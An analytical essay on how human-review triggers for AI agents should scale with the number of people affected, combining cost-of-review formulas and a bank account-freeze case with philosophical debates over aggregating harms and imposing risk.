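# How AI oversight triggers should scale with the number of people affected

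## What an oversight trigger is and four ways it can depend on numbers

An oversight trigger is a condition that requires a human to review or approve an AI system's action before it goes ahead. Triggers matter most for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can take actions such as sending messages, moving money and changing records. Nobody can check every step an agent takes, so whoever deploys one has to decide which actions are serious enough to stop for. That depends partly on how badly an action could hurt someone and partly on how many people it could hurt. The number of people is harder to account for. If an action that affects a thousand people deserves some amount of human attention, the same action affecting a million people could deserve the same amount, more but less than a thousand times as much, exactly a thousand times as much, or more than that.

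A bank might let an AI agent freeze accounts that look fraudulent. The agent usually works alone, but an oversight trigger might require it to ask the fraud team before freezing more than 500 accounts with one instruction. The agent then pauses and shows an employee which accounts it would freeze and why, and the employee approves, changes or refuses the instruction. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls such a pause a human-in-the-loop checkpoint. Some published triggers don't depend on the number of people affected. For instance, the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an action to a human if the agent is unlikely to succeed, if nobody can undo the action, or if it costs more than a set budget.

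### Three meanings of "number affected"

Bank of America has already automated this kind of decision, with a much cruder tool than an AI agent. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, describes the case, though the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The bank ran prepaid cards for people on unemployment benefits. Until late September 2020, when a cardholder reported a payment they had not made, staff might compare the payment's location with the cardholder's home, look at cash-machine footage or call the cardholder. Claims surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank switched to an automatic filter with three warning signs. If a claim matched any one of them, the bank rejected it and generally froze the account. People went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their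 cars.

How many people did this affect? The answer depends on what one counts.

An ordinary freeze affects one person, but a single action can affect many. In December 2020 the bank discovered that it had failed for about two months to freeze the accounts its filter flagged. It then froze most of them on or about the same day.

A second count includes everyone a rule applies to over its lifetime. The filter alone decided the claims of more than 100,000 cardholders. A decision-level trigger, which applies to each freeze separately, would have counted one person each time, while a policy-level trigger, which applies to the filter before anyone switches it on, would have counted the whole group. Luo and Leon-Garcia use a similar division in their software design, where one component checks each proposed action and another monitors aggregate behaviour.

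The third distinction is between people at risk and people harmed. Every cardholder whose claim went through the filter risked a wrong rejection, and the CFPB found that tens of thousands in California alone received one.

### Deriving a trigger from the cost of review

Suppose one review costs c, in the same units as the harm it might prevent. The action goes wrong with probability p, and review prevents a share r of those failures. Let n be the headcount and h the harm to each person. The stakes function, S(n), turns h and n into one figure for how much is lost if the action fails. Without review the expected loss is p·S(n). With review it is c plus whatever slips past the reviewer, (1 − r)·p·S(n). Review is the cheaper option when

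r·p·S(n) > c

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, describe this comparison as standard and trace it to C. K. Chow's work on classifiers that may decline to decide. Their example is a program that predicts on which days the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They treat a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as an expert review and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the expert is always right, a day the program labels safe should go to the expert once the chance of error passes 1 per cent, and a day it labels warm only once the chance passes 33 per cent. The thresholds differ only because one mistake is worse than the other. The number of people affected also changes how bad a mistake is, so the larger S(n) is, the lower the chance of error must be for an agent to act alone.

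*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives an equivalent condition. Under its condition, a person should check an item when q < 1 − r_H − c/L, where q is the probability that the item is correct, r_H is the probability of an error that survives review, and L is the loss from an error. Substituting p for 1 − q, (1 − r)·p for r_H and S(n) for L gives the formula above. But L is a single quantity in the paper, and the condition doesn't specify how it should grow when an error affects more people.

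One simple way to fill that gap is S(n) = h·n^α. The exponent α sets the shape. At α = 0 the stakes are flat, the same for one person as for a million. Between 0 and 1 they are sublinear and rise more slowly than the headcount, at 1 they are linear and rise in proportion to it, and above 1 they are superlinear and rise faster. Solving for the headcount at which review starts to pay gives

n₀ = (c / (r·p·h))^(1/α)

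With α = 0 there is nothing to solve, since n has dropped out.

For example, the agent plans to put a short hold on a batch of accounts. A mistaken hold causes each customer inconvenience worth about a dollar, so h = 1, and an employee's review costs $100. The hold is a mistake 2 per cent of the time and the employee catches half of the mistakes, so r·p = 0.01. Review is then worth its cost once S(n) passes 10,000. Under the linear rule, the agent sends the batch to a human above 10,000 people. With α = 0.5 that threshold rises to 100 million, and with α = 1.5 it falls to about 464.

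A logarithmic rule, S(n) = h·(1 + ln n), is sublinear too, but much flatter. It would require a headcount with more than 4,300 digits, whereas the whole population of the world brings S(n) only to about 24. So in practice the agent never asks, and under the flat rule it never asks at all. The picture changes when each person stands to lose more:

| Stakes function | Review above this headcount, h = 1 | h = 1,000 | h = 20,000 |
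|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: h | never | never | any headcount |
| Logarithmic: h·(1 + ln n) | in practice never | about 8,100 | any headcount |
| Sublinear: h·n^0.5 | 100 million | 100 | any headcount |
| Linear: h·n | 10,000 | 10 | any headcount |
| Superlinear: h·n^1.5 | about 464 | 4 | any headcount |

The exponent also determines how far a bad estimate of r·p shifts the trigger point. If r·p is really 0.005, half the assumed figure, the trigger point doubles to 20,000 under the linear rule, quadruples to 400 million for α = 0.5, and rises only to about 737 for α = 1.5. This sensitivity is a drawback of sublinear rules because the estimates are poor. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook with a similar model of when to review an agent's actions, acknowledges that nobody has estimated the model's parameters.

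Whether the choice of curve matters depends on which of the three meanings of "number affected" a trigger uses. If a filter freezes accounts one at a time, a trigger applied to each decision has n = 1, and n^α is 1 for any exponent. All of these curves then give the same result. They differ only when the trigger counts the people affected by a batch of decisions or by the filter as a whole.

The formula assumes that a failure affects all n people together. Suppose an agent manages a million accounts. A faulty instruction might have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly freezing all of them, or the agent might make scattered errors that are practically certain to freeze about 10,000. With h = 1, the linear rule puts the expected stakes at 10,000 in both cases. With α = 0.5, they are 10 for the faulty instruction and 100 for the scattered errors. With α = 1.5, the faulty instruction has the higher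 stakes, at 10 million against 1 million. Anyone who uses a nonlinear rule therefore has to say whether n is the number of people at risk or the number harmed, a distinction that a linear rule lets one ignore.

### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes that a review takes the same amount of work however many people the action affects. That is reasonable if the employee reads one instruction and judges whether it makes sense, but not if they have to open every account. Bank of America faced the second situation. According to an internal presentation from September 2020, establishing fraud would take a detailed look at specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

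If review costs 100 per person instead of 100 per action, the results change a great deal. Under the linear rule, the headcount cancels out, and with h = 1 the agent never asks. For α = 1.5, the trigger point moves from about 464 people to 100 million. For α = 0.5, the agent asks about small groups but not large ones, because the stakes per person shrink as the group grows while the review cost per person stays the same. With h = 20,000, it would ask before an action affecting three people but not before one affecting five. Hardly anyone would want that. Having a reviewer check a sample of the accounts can avoid the problem, but it catches fewer errors.

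The other assumption is that reviewers catch errors. Yu and colleagues show that handing cases to a person raises accuracy only if that person is right more often than the program on those same cases. In the river study, the break-even point was about 93 per cent. A deployer can measure r directly by slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, along with a limit on each reviewer's load.

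An error that is easy to suspect may still be hard to fix, so r needs a separate estimate from p. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this on 720 machine-written answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. Ranking the answers by risk alone and ranking them by risk, fixability and impact together caught almost the same number of wrong ones. But the first ranking left 88 per cent of the wrong answers uncorrected, and the second left 72 per cent. The test used fixed rules in place of human reviewers, so the size of the gap may be different with real staff.

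When reviewers are weaker, r is lower and the trigger point rises, so the agent asks less often because asking does little good. An organisation that has promised a fixed level of reliability instead sends more cases to humans when reviewers are weaker. In *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether business agents are reliable enough to deploy, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent raised the average share of cases sent to humans by 23 percentage points.

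### Why a flat rule can still be strict

A rule that ignores the number of people affected is lax when the harm to each person is a dollar. But once the harm to one person exceeds c / (r·p), here 10,000, every rule requires review even if only one person is affected, as the last column of the table shows. The exponent therefore matters only when no single person's harm would justify a review by itself.

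A flat rule can also set a much lower bar for severity than the formula does, or ignore the cost of review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a flat rule that an agent may never make a decision with legal effect on a person without review, whatever the review costs. A flat rule requiring human review before anyone was cut off from their benefits would have applied to Bank of America's first freeze. A linear rule with a threshold of 10,000 people, applied to each freeze separately, would not have triggered review of any of them.

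The choice of curve is partly a moral question about whether harms to different people add up. Full aggregation is the view that they do, so enough small harms outweigh any large one. No aggregation is the view that they never do, so only the worst individual harm counts. Limited aggregation is the view that harms add up only when each is close enough in size to the harm they are weighed against. The linear function is the simplest version of full aggregation, though any curve that rises without limit would fit it, and the flat function matches the no-aggregation view. No single curve represents limited aggregation, because on that view whether a customer's lost dollar counts at all depends on what somebody else stands to lose if the agent waits.

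## The transmitter room: do many small harms outweigh one large one?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man called Jones trapped in a television station's transmitter room. Electrical equipment has fallen on his arm, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left. Waiting until it ends wouldn't make his injury worse, but the shocks would continue. Scanlon thinks we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

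Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people would agree. One of his readers added that the comparison is uneven, because Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, and that our intuitions about large numbers are bad. Psychologists have studied how people misjudge large numbers. The unevenness is easier to fix, and later writers often do so by replacing the football match with headaches or lost fingers, so that there is harm on both sides.

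John Taurek had already raised the question for harms of equal size. In his example, which Lawlor retells in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, a supply of medicine can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek was inclined to toss a coin. His example varies only the number of people, whereas Scanlon's also varies the size of the harm. An AI agent will face both kinds of choice, and there are three main views about how to make them.

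### Adding everything up

Under full aggregation, five deaths are worse than one, so the five get the medicine. To decide about Jones, we compare his hour of shocks with the viewers' total disappointment. If 100 million people are watching, freeing him at once is right only if his hour of shocks is more than 100 million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results, would say that those rules require us to free the man in the transmitter room. But with a large enough audience, the viewers' combined loss would outweigh his harm, and defenders of full aggregation accept this. Alastair Norcross argued in articles from 1997 and 1998 that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

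The main reason to accept such a conclusion is that a person's harm seems to matter just as much whether or not other people are hurt too. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, rejects full aggregation but uses a similar idea to argue against a modified version of it, in which the total badness levels off as more people are affected, so that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. The total for severe disabilities would level off too. Once enough people faced a severe disability, sparing one more person from it would do less good than sparing someone a headache.

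The square-root rule, S(n) = h·n^0.5, has no ceiling but has the same problem. If losing a finger is 1,000 times as bad as a headache, then after about 250,000 lost fingers the next one adds less to the total than a single headache would on its own. An organisation might still choose a sublinear trigger for practical reasons, but the rule is hard to defend as a measure of how much harm people suffer.

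Giving extra weight to people who are badly off is a better way to protect Jones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases that Derek Parfit used to argue for this. In the first, Blue faces 100 days of pain and some other people face ten days each. Plain addition favours the others if there are more than ten of them, yet most people would help Blue. In the second, everyone faces 100 days, and we can spare either Blue all 100 or everyone, including Blue, ten. Blue still has the most to gain, but helping only Blue now seems wrong. Parfit concluded that Blue has a special claim in the first case because Blue is so much worse off than the others. In a trigger formula, this weighting raises h for people who are badly off and leaves the exponent at 1.

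### Counting only the largest individual harm

In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) denied that suffering adds up across people. If everyone in a crowd has a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. If suffering matters because of what it is like for the person who has it, a total that nobody experiences gives us no further reason to act.

Scanlon built a similar idea into his moral theory, contractualism. As van Gils (2019) explains in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, the theory holds that an act is wrong if it would break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf. A viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of the match, but not about the total loss to all 100 million viewers, and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

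Taurek's own position was more radical than a rule of helping whoever would suffer most. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructed his argument with two strangers, one of whom will lose their life and the other an arm. The stranger with the threatened arm may choose to save it. Taurek assumed that our duties must be the same as that stranger's, so we can have no duty to save the life instead. Parfit asked whether we differ from the stranger in any relevant way, and an obvious difference is that it isn't our arm. People may favour their own limbs in a way that a rescuer, or a bank's software, may not. A no-aggregation rule for an AI agent can therefore be based on the largest individual harm without adopting all of Taurek's position.

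Such a rule still runs into difficulty when the harms are equal. David and each of the five have the same complaint, and tossing a coin gives all six an even chance, the most any procedure can guarantee everyone. Scanlon and Frances Kamm both wanted to save the larger group without adding complaints together. They argued that one of the five balances David, which leaves four people with nobody to balance them, and that tossing a coin would treat those four as if they weren't there. Michael Otsuka objected, and Henning (2023) agrees in *Numbers without aggregation*, that comparing people one at a time shows only that David ties with each of the five. A second person can break the tie only if the first is still counted alongside them, and that amounts to adding.

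The view that only the largest individual harm counts is even harder to defend when the harms are almost equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Parfit's work in which either one person suffers agony for 100 years or a million people suffer it for 100 years minus a day. On this view we should spare the one person, but very few people would.

### Adding up only comparable harms

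Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep both common reactions. Under this view, we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from losing a finger, but enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. It is hard to say which harms are close enough in severity to be weighed against each other.

Steuwer adopts a test that Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2014 for whether a smaller harm is relevant to a larger one. The test is whether someone facing the smaller harm could permissibly save themselves from it instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. A person about to become paraplegic probably could, even if the stranger would die, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A person with a headache could not. Since they may not put their own headache first, they can hardly complain when a rescuer with no special attachment to them doesn't either. Similarly, a football fan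 alone with Jones could not permissibly leave him in agony to watch the rest of the match, so the viewers' claims are not relevant to his, however many viewers there are.

Kamm gave a different explanation, arguing that even taking somebody's finger into account would disrespect a dying person. She also thought that tiny harms shouldn't settle a choice between otherwise equal options. If we can save only one of two people, we shouldn't choose one because doing so would also cure a third person's sore throat.

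These tests rely on moral judgements about what people may do for themselves, so software couldn't apply them by looking up a number, and somebody would have to sort the harms in advance. According to van Gils, relevance views also work only when no more than two groups are competing. He would rather give up the verdict about Jones than accept such a narrow theory.

### From a death to a headache in small steps

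Norcross and others have pressed an argument against putting a boundary between large and small harms. Harms can be arranged in a series from death down to a mild headache, each only slightly less bad than the one before. At every step, it seems better to spare enough people the lesser harm than to spare one person the greater. If we ought to prefer B to A and C to B, then surely we ought to prefer C to A. By this reasoning, some number of headaches outweighs a death.

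One way to resist is to claim that at some step, no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater one. But the harms at each step are nearly the same, and it would be strange if sparing a billion people 99 days of pain could never outweigh sparing one person 100 days. The other way is to accept each step but deny that "outweighs" carries over from one step to the next, as limited aggregation does. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) gives an example with one death, 1,000 lost arms and a million lost fingers. The arms outweigh the death and the fingers outweigh the arms, but the death outweighs the fingers, so the preferences are circular.

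Circular preferences are a serious problem. Someone could lead an agent with such preferences through a series of swaps, each at a small loss, until it was back at its original option and worse off. But the small-steps argument doesn't establish how many headaches it would take to outweigh a death. Suppose the series contains twenty harms, from death down to a headache. If each step needs twice as many people as the last, about 524,000 headaches outweigh a death. If each step needs ten times as many, the figure is 10^19, more than a billion times the population of the world. So a full aggregationist might never in practice let anyone die to prevent headaches. Whether small harms to ten million people could outweigh a death depends on the exchange rate between harms, which the argument doesn't provide.

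### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) attacked limited aggregation with cases in which people on the same side face harms of different sizes. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* restates the problem with simple numbers. A hospital can send its resources to only one of two wards. Two lost fingers count as much as one lost limb, two lost limbs as much as one case of paraplegia, and two cases of paraplegia as much as one death. Paraplegia and lost limbs are relevant to death, but lost fingers are not.

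| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers |
| New arrivals | 100 lost limbs | 5 lost limbs |

At first the hospital should help Ward A, since fingers can't count against a death. When the new patients arrive, the hospital starts by comparing the death with Ward B's five limbs. Four limbs would match the death, so five outweigh it. The hospital then compares Ward A's 100 limbs with Ward B's 1,000 fingers. The fingers outweigh the limbs, since 200 would have been enough to match them. The hospital should now help Ward B, even though Ward A received twenty times as many new patients with the same injury.

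A limited view can avoid this reversal by matching the claims in another order, but Horton's dilemma is that it then goes wrong when choices are combined. Under such a view, a hospital should prevent five lost limbs rather than one death, and 1,000 lost fingers rather than 100 cases of paraplegia. Now suppose the patients facing death and paraplegia are in one ward, and those facing lost limbs and fingers are in another. The hospital would reach the same choice if it started with one death in the first ward against 1,000 lost fingers in the second, then added the 100 cases of paraplegia to the first and the five lost limbs to the second. To avoid another reversal, it must help the first ward, even though it would have helped neither of that ward's groups when the choices were separate.

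Hart agrees that any view that allows the reversal must be rejected, but he avoids it by matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the table, Ward B's five limbs are then matched with five of Ward A's 100. Nothing is left to outweigh the death, so Ward A wins, as it should.

He also shows that every limited view faces the problem about combining choices. If we pair the same four groups differently, with the death against the fingers and the paraplegia against the limbs, both of the groups that lost before now win. Hart thinks this is harmless because things often change in value when they are combined. A bookend is worth more with its partner, and a team of the best individual players can lose to a team that plays well together. Similarly, a lost finger may count against paraplegia but not when somebody's life is also at stake.

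Horton had tried to show that this is absurd with an example about buttons. A rescuer uses one pair of buttons to choose between preventing the death and saving the limbs, and another to choose between preventing the paraplegia and saving the fingers. If the rescuer's arms are too short to press a button in each pair at once, the choices look separate, and the rescuer should save the limbs and fingers. With longer arms, they look like one choice, and the answer may be different. Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant because the choices count as one only if making the first restricts the second, for example because two of the buttons share a wire.

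That deals with the example, but the answer still depends on how the buttons are wired. On Hart's view, a rescuer with independent buttons should save the limbs and fingers, while a rescuer with linked buttons should save the dying person and the 100 facing paraplegia. This is awkward for software, because engineers decide whether an agent handles cases independently or makes them compete for the same resources. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) finds that a later argument of Horton's rests on a related conflict between limited aggregation and certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and rejects those principles.

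Steuwer proposes another solution, in which claims balance each other from the strongest down. Each person with a strong claim can also veto harms that are irrelevant to their own, so that those harms can't be the reason they aren't saved. In the table, the dying patient would veto the finger injuries, and Ward A would take priority. The veto also explains why a sore throat can't break a tie between two lives.

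But Steuwer's view allows reversals of its own. In his examples, ten mild impairments match one moderate impairment and ten moderate ones match one severe impairment, while mild impairments are irrelevant to severe ones. A group with one severe and eleven mild impairments therefore takes priority over a group with eleven moderate ones. Adding one severe impairment to each group reverses the result, because the new patient in the moderate group can veto the mild impairments. Steuwer accepts this and argues that the justifications available to the patients have changed. The result still flips if the first group also gains an extra mild impairment, so a group can go from winning to losing even though it gained strictly more than its rival. Hart's matching rule handles such additions better, although he leaves its full defence to other work.

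### Three islands in the fog

Kowalczyk turns the circle of one death, 1,000 arms and a million fingers into a problem about policies. The three groups live on islands A, B and C, and a ship has medicine for only one island. In thick fog, the captain knows only that the ship is equally likely to be in any of three positions: close to A with B further off, close to B with C further off, or close to C with A further off. In each position, the third island is out of reach. People on the further island would wait longer for help, which is stressful.

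Limited aggregation favours the further island in all three positions, so it seems the captain should head there without waiting for the fog to clear. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue under either plan, and going to the further island adds a stressful delay, so all 1,001,001 of them would prefer the captain to go to the nearer one.

The circle causes the trouble. Full aggregation would save the million fingers rather than the one life, so it would send the ship to the nearer island in the third position and never choose a plan that is worse for everybody. A defender of limited aggregation has to decide whether to judge the plan by each person's prospects beforehand or by what happens in each position, a choice that also matters for small risks spread over many people. Kowalczyk expects some readers to give up limited aggregation and others to make that choice, so the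 puzzle is a difficulty for the view but doesn't refute it. The puzzle matters for automated systems because they follow standing plans. A trigger that applied limited aggregation to each decision would endorse every voyage to the further island, while a policy-level review of everyone's prospects would reject the plan.

### Numbers as votes

Henning has a reason to count people that doesn't involve adding up their harms. A surgeon may be sure that an operation would save a patient's life but still needs the patient's consent, because the decision belongs to the patient. Henning applies this to a case where a boat can reach only one of two islands, with one castaway on the first and two on the second. The castaways' claims to rescue conflict, but each also has a claim to a say in the decision, and they can all have an equal say.

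To show what an equal say requires, he uses a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a definite verdict, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one person's change of mind break a tie. If all three castaways vote for their own rescue, the boat goes to the island with two people. The castaways' vote decides this, so the argument doesn't depend on two deaths being worse than one. If they had voted for a coin toss, the rescuer should have tossed a coin. If the rescuer can't contact them, the next best thing is to estimate how they would vote.

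When the harms are unequal, Henning suggests giving people votes in proportion to their stakes, and no vote to people whose stakes are comparatively trivial. He would also give a vote to anyone whose stake is close to that of someone who already has one. The circular preferences of limited aggregation then look less paradoxical, because different people are voting each time. He accepts that adding equal numbers of people with threatened legs to both sides can give the vote to people with threatened fingers, who then outvote someone facing death. That result makes sense for an election, but it would give the person who dies little reason to accept the outcome.

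Each person with enough at stake in an AI agent's action has a claim to a say, even if nobody else is affected, and Henning's theory doesn't make denying that claim worse for each of them when there are a million others. The argument that an agent should ask a human more readily when it affects more people, because it would otherwise deny more people a say, adds up these claims in the way that Taurek refused to add up headaches.

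Reviewing a decision is also different from giving the people it affects a say. In one of Henning's examples, the captain overrules the castaways because it is his boat, and Henning thinks this is wrong because their lives are at stake. A bank employee who approves a freeze is in the captain's position, since the approval gives the bank a say but not the customers. Henning also limits his defence of majority voting to rescues, in which everyone at least wants a decision. Customers whose accounts are about to be frozen may prefer no decision at all. He does think that people are normally entitled to a say when someone uses their property or puts them at risk, but this supports asking the customer, even if there is only one.

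Headcount still matters for a practical reason. An agent can ask one customer what they want, but it usually can't get an answer from a million, who will disagree in any case. Somebody has to estimate what they would choose or design a fair way to consult them, and a human reviewer is well suited to that. But this need arises whenever people disagree or can't be reached, which can happen with two people. Henning's argument therefore gives someone who rejects aggregation a reason to want more oversight of some large actions, but no reason to think the stakes rise steadily with headcount.

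### From whom to save to when to ask

Each of the three main views leads to a different trigger. Let h₁ to hₙ be the harms to the n people affected if the action goes wrong. As before, p is the probability that it does, r is the share of failures that a review prevents, and c is what the review costs. Full aggregation requires review when

r·p·(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) > c

If everyone's harm is the same, this is the linear rule. With no aggregation, the sum gives way to the largest single harm:

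r·p·max(h₁, …, hₙ) > c

Limited aggregation keeps the sum but includes only harms that are large enough to count. In other words, it has a severity gate followed by a count. With the bank's earlier figures, stakes above $10,000 justify a review. If the gate is at $1,000 per person, the three triggers give these results:

| View | A million people lose $1 each | 20 people lose $1,000 each | One person loses $20,000 |
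|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | review | review | review |
| No aggregation | no review | no review | review |
| Limited aggregation | no review | review | review |

A fixed gate simplifies the philosophers' version, in which whether a harm counts depends on what it is weighed against. If a review takes only some staff time, a limited aggregationist could add up the million lost dollars and ask for one. If waiting for the review would let a thief empty somebody's life savings, the lost dollars no longer count. The fixed gate is easier to program, but it is open to the small-steps argument. An action that costs a million people $999 each would go ahead unreviewed, while one that costs eleven people $1,000 each would be stopped for review.

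The no-aggregation trigger still depends partly on headcount, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who is unusually vulnerable. Suppose a mistaken hold is a minor nuisance for most customers, but one in 10,000 needs the money for urgent medicine and would suffer a harm worth $20,000. A batch of 100 accounts has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a batch of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. The expected size of the largest harm passes $10,000 at about 6,900 accounts, so even someone who never adds up harms could require review above that point. With full aggregation, counting each nuisance as $1, the expected total would pass $10,000 at about 3,300 accounts. The expected largest harm levels off once the batch is almost sure to include a vulnerable customer, while the total keeps growing. The argument also assumes that we judge a batch by the harm someone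 ends up suffering rather than by each customer's own risk, which is one in 10,000 whatever the batch size.

All of these triggers are based on theories about whom to save, but deciding when to ask is a different problem. Somebody has to lose in a rescue case, whereas a review may do almost no harm to the people affected. One could agree with Scanlon that no number of viewers outweighs Jones and still want an automated system to check with an engineer before it cuts off the broadcast to 100 million people, if the engineer answers within seconds. If the answer takes ten minutes, Jones is shocked for ten more minutes, so Scanlon's reason for freeing him at once is also a reason not to ask.

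The value of asking also depends on what the agent might be wrong about. In rescue cases the facts are given, but an agent may have misread them. The alarm from the transmitter room could be false, and an engineer could check by looking at a camera. Choosing between one death and 1,000 lost arms is much harder, but if the engineer is no better at it than the agent, r is close to zero and the formula gives little reason to ask.

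## A higher speed limit for self-driving cars: small risks to many people

Unlike the rescuers in the previous cases, an official who sets speed limits usually doesn't know who will suffer or how badly. In *Moral Priorities under Risk* (2017), a paper in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Chad Lee-Stronach describes an official deciding whether to raise the limit for autonomous vehicles. A higher limit would please many passengers but make pedestrians slightly more likely to die. Most people think it would be wrong to let somebody die so that others can get home sooner, no matter how many others benefit. But raising the limit only slightly increases the risk of death, and people impose such risks on each other every day.

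Suppose that ten million people walk near these roads, and the higher limit gives each of them an extra one-in-a-million risk of death over the next year, independent of everyone else's. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, uses the same figures for a flu vaccine. The expected number of deaths is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10, and the chance that nobody dies is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.005 per cent

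The higher speed limit adds little risk for any one pedestrian, but it is almost certain to kill somebody. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, cites a figure of about one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, so each pedestrian's extra risk is roughly that of ten trips.

Under full aggregation, the official compares ten deaths with the passengers' total gain, which can be done crudely by measuring both in hours. If each pedestrian who dies loses 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, ten deaths add up to 3.5 million lost hours. Ten million passengers would save the same total if each saved 21 minutes a year. This comparison is too favorable to the higher limit, because spending an hour in a car isn't as bad as losing an hour of life. But even if an hour of life counted for much more than an hour of travel, full aggregation would still justify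 ten deaths for a large enough saving.

People who reject full aggregation have to decide whether to assess each person's complaint ex ante, by that person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what happens to whoever turns out to be unlucky. The two methods give opposite answers about the speed limit.

### Judging by each person's prospects

Frick (2015) developed the ex ante method into a theory called ex ante contractualism in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2020) explains in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* that, on this theory, we should follow principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, and the strength of a claim depends on how much a policy is worth to that person beforehand. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 350,000 hours is an expected loss of 21 minutes. A passenger who would save an hour a year therefore has a stronger claim than any pedestrian, and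 the official may raise the limit. The number of pedestrians makes no difference. If all eight billion people in the world bore the same risk, about 8,000 would die, but each person's claim would still be worth only 21 minutes.

The best support for this approach is a standard vaccine example that Francis describes. A hundred million children face a serious but non-fatal disease. A vaccine would prevent it but give each child a one-in-a-million risk of death, so about a hundred children would die. Every child has better prospects with the vaccine, and a parent who understood the figures would choose it. Refusing it to protect the hundred who would die would worsen every child's prospects.

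Pedestrians who never ride in these cars bear the risk without the benefit. Fried discusses the similar case of Amish farmers who live under a flight path and gain almost nothing from air travel. Ex ante contractualism gives people in this position a complaint, but it is tiny, and a passenger's saved hour outweighs it.

A lottery case is a much bigger problem for the ex ante method. Francis imagines that we can save either Ted, who will certainly die without our help, or 800 people whom a random draw will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Before the draw, each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, so none has a claim nearly as strong as Ted's. Under the ex ante method, we should therefore save Ted and let the 800 die.

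Frick wouldn't accept that result. He treats individual complaints as only one part of morality and thinks that the benefit to the 800 may outweigh Ted's complaint. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, thinks this approach fails. If total well-being can outweigh complaints, then curing enough headaches can outweigh saving a life, which is what Frick's theory was supposed to prevent. Frick could limit the kinds of well-being that count, but Francis replies that the limit alone would then explain the verdicts, making the ex ante complaints redundant.

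The method also depends heavily on what the decision-maker knows. Fried discusses an example by Sophia Reibetanz in which a hundred labourers are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. A passer-by can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If the mine is not disarmed, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1 in 100 chance of being injured, so each one's complaint is a tenth as strong as the passer-by's (1/100 × 10), and the passer-by may walk on. If the passer-by learned which labourer would step on the mine, that labourer's complaint would be ten times as strong as the passer-by's, and the passer-by would be obliged to disarm it.

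This is awkward for an AI agent, because its information may depend on which records it has opened. A bank's agent that never checks which customers are about to pay rent would estimate a small risk for each of them, while one that checks would estimate a large risk for a few, so the ex ante stakes are lower for the agent that doesn't check. Francis suggests using each person's own assessment of the risk they face, but he defends this only for cases where the decision-maker and the people at risk have the same information. That may not be true here, because customers usually know when their rent is due and the agent may not have that information.

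### Judging by what happens to the unlucky

Rüger defends an ex post approach instead. He thinks we should compare the expected strongest complaint against each option and choose the option where it is weakest. With the higher speed limit, at least one pedestrian dies in 99.995 per cent of possible outcomes, so the expected strongest complaint is almost as strong as a complaint against certain death. The strongest complaint against keeping the old limit comes from a passenger who loses an hour or two, so on this approach the official should keep it. In the lottery case, somebody will die whichever group we help, so we no longer favour Ted over the New Yorkers merely because we don't know their names.

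The ex post approach also fits people's view that when a pedestrian dies in an accident, the family is owed compensation. If the pedestrian had almost no complaint against the higher limit, it is unclear why anyone should owe the family anything. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain this duty to compensate.

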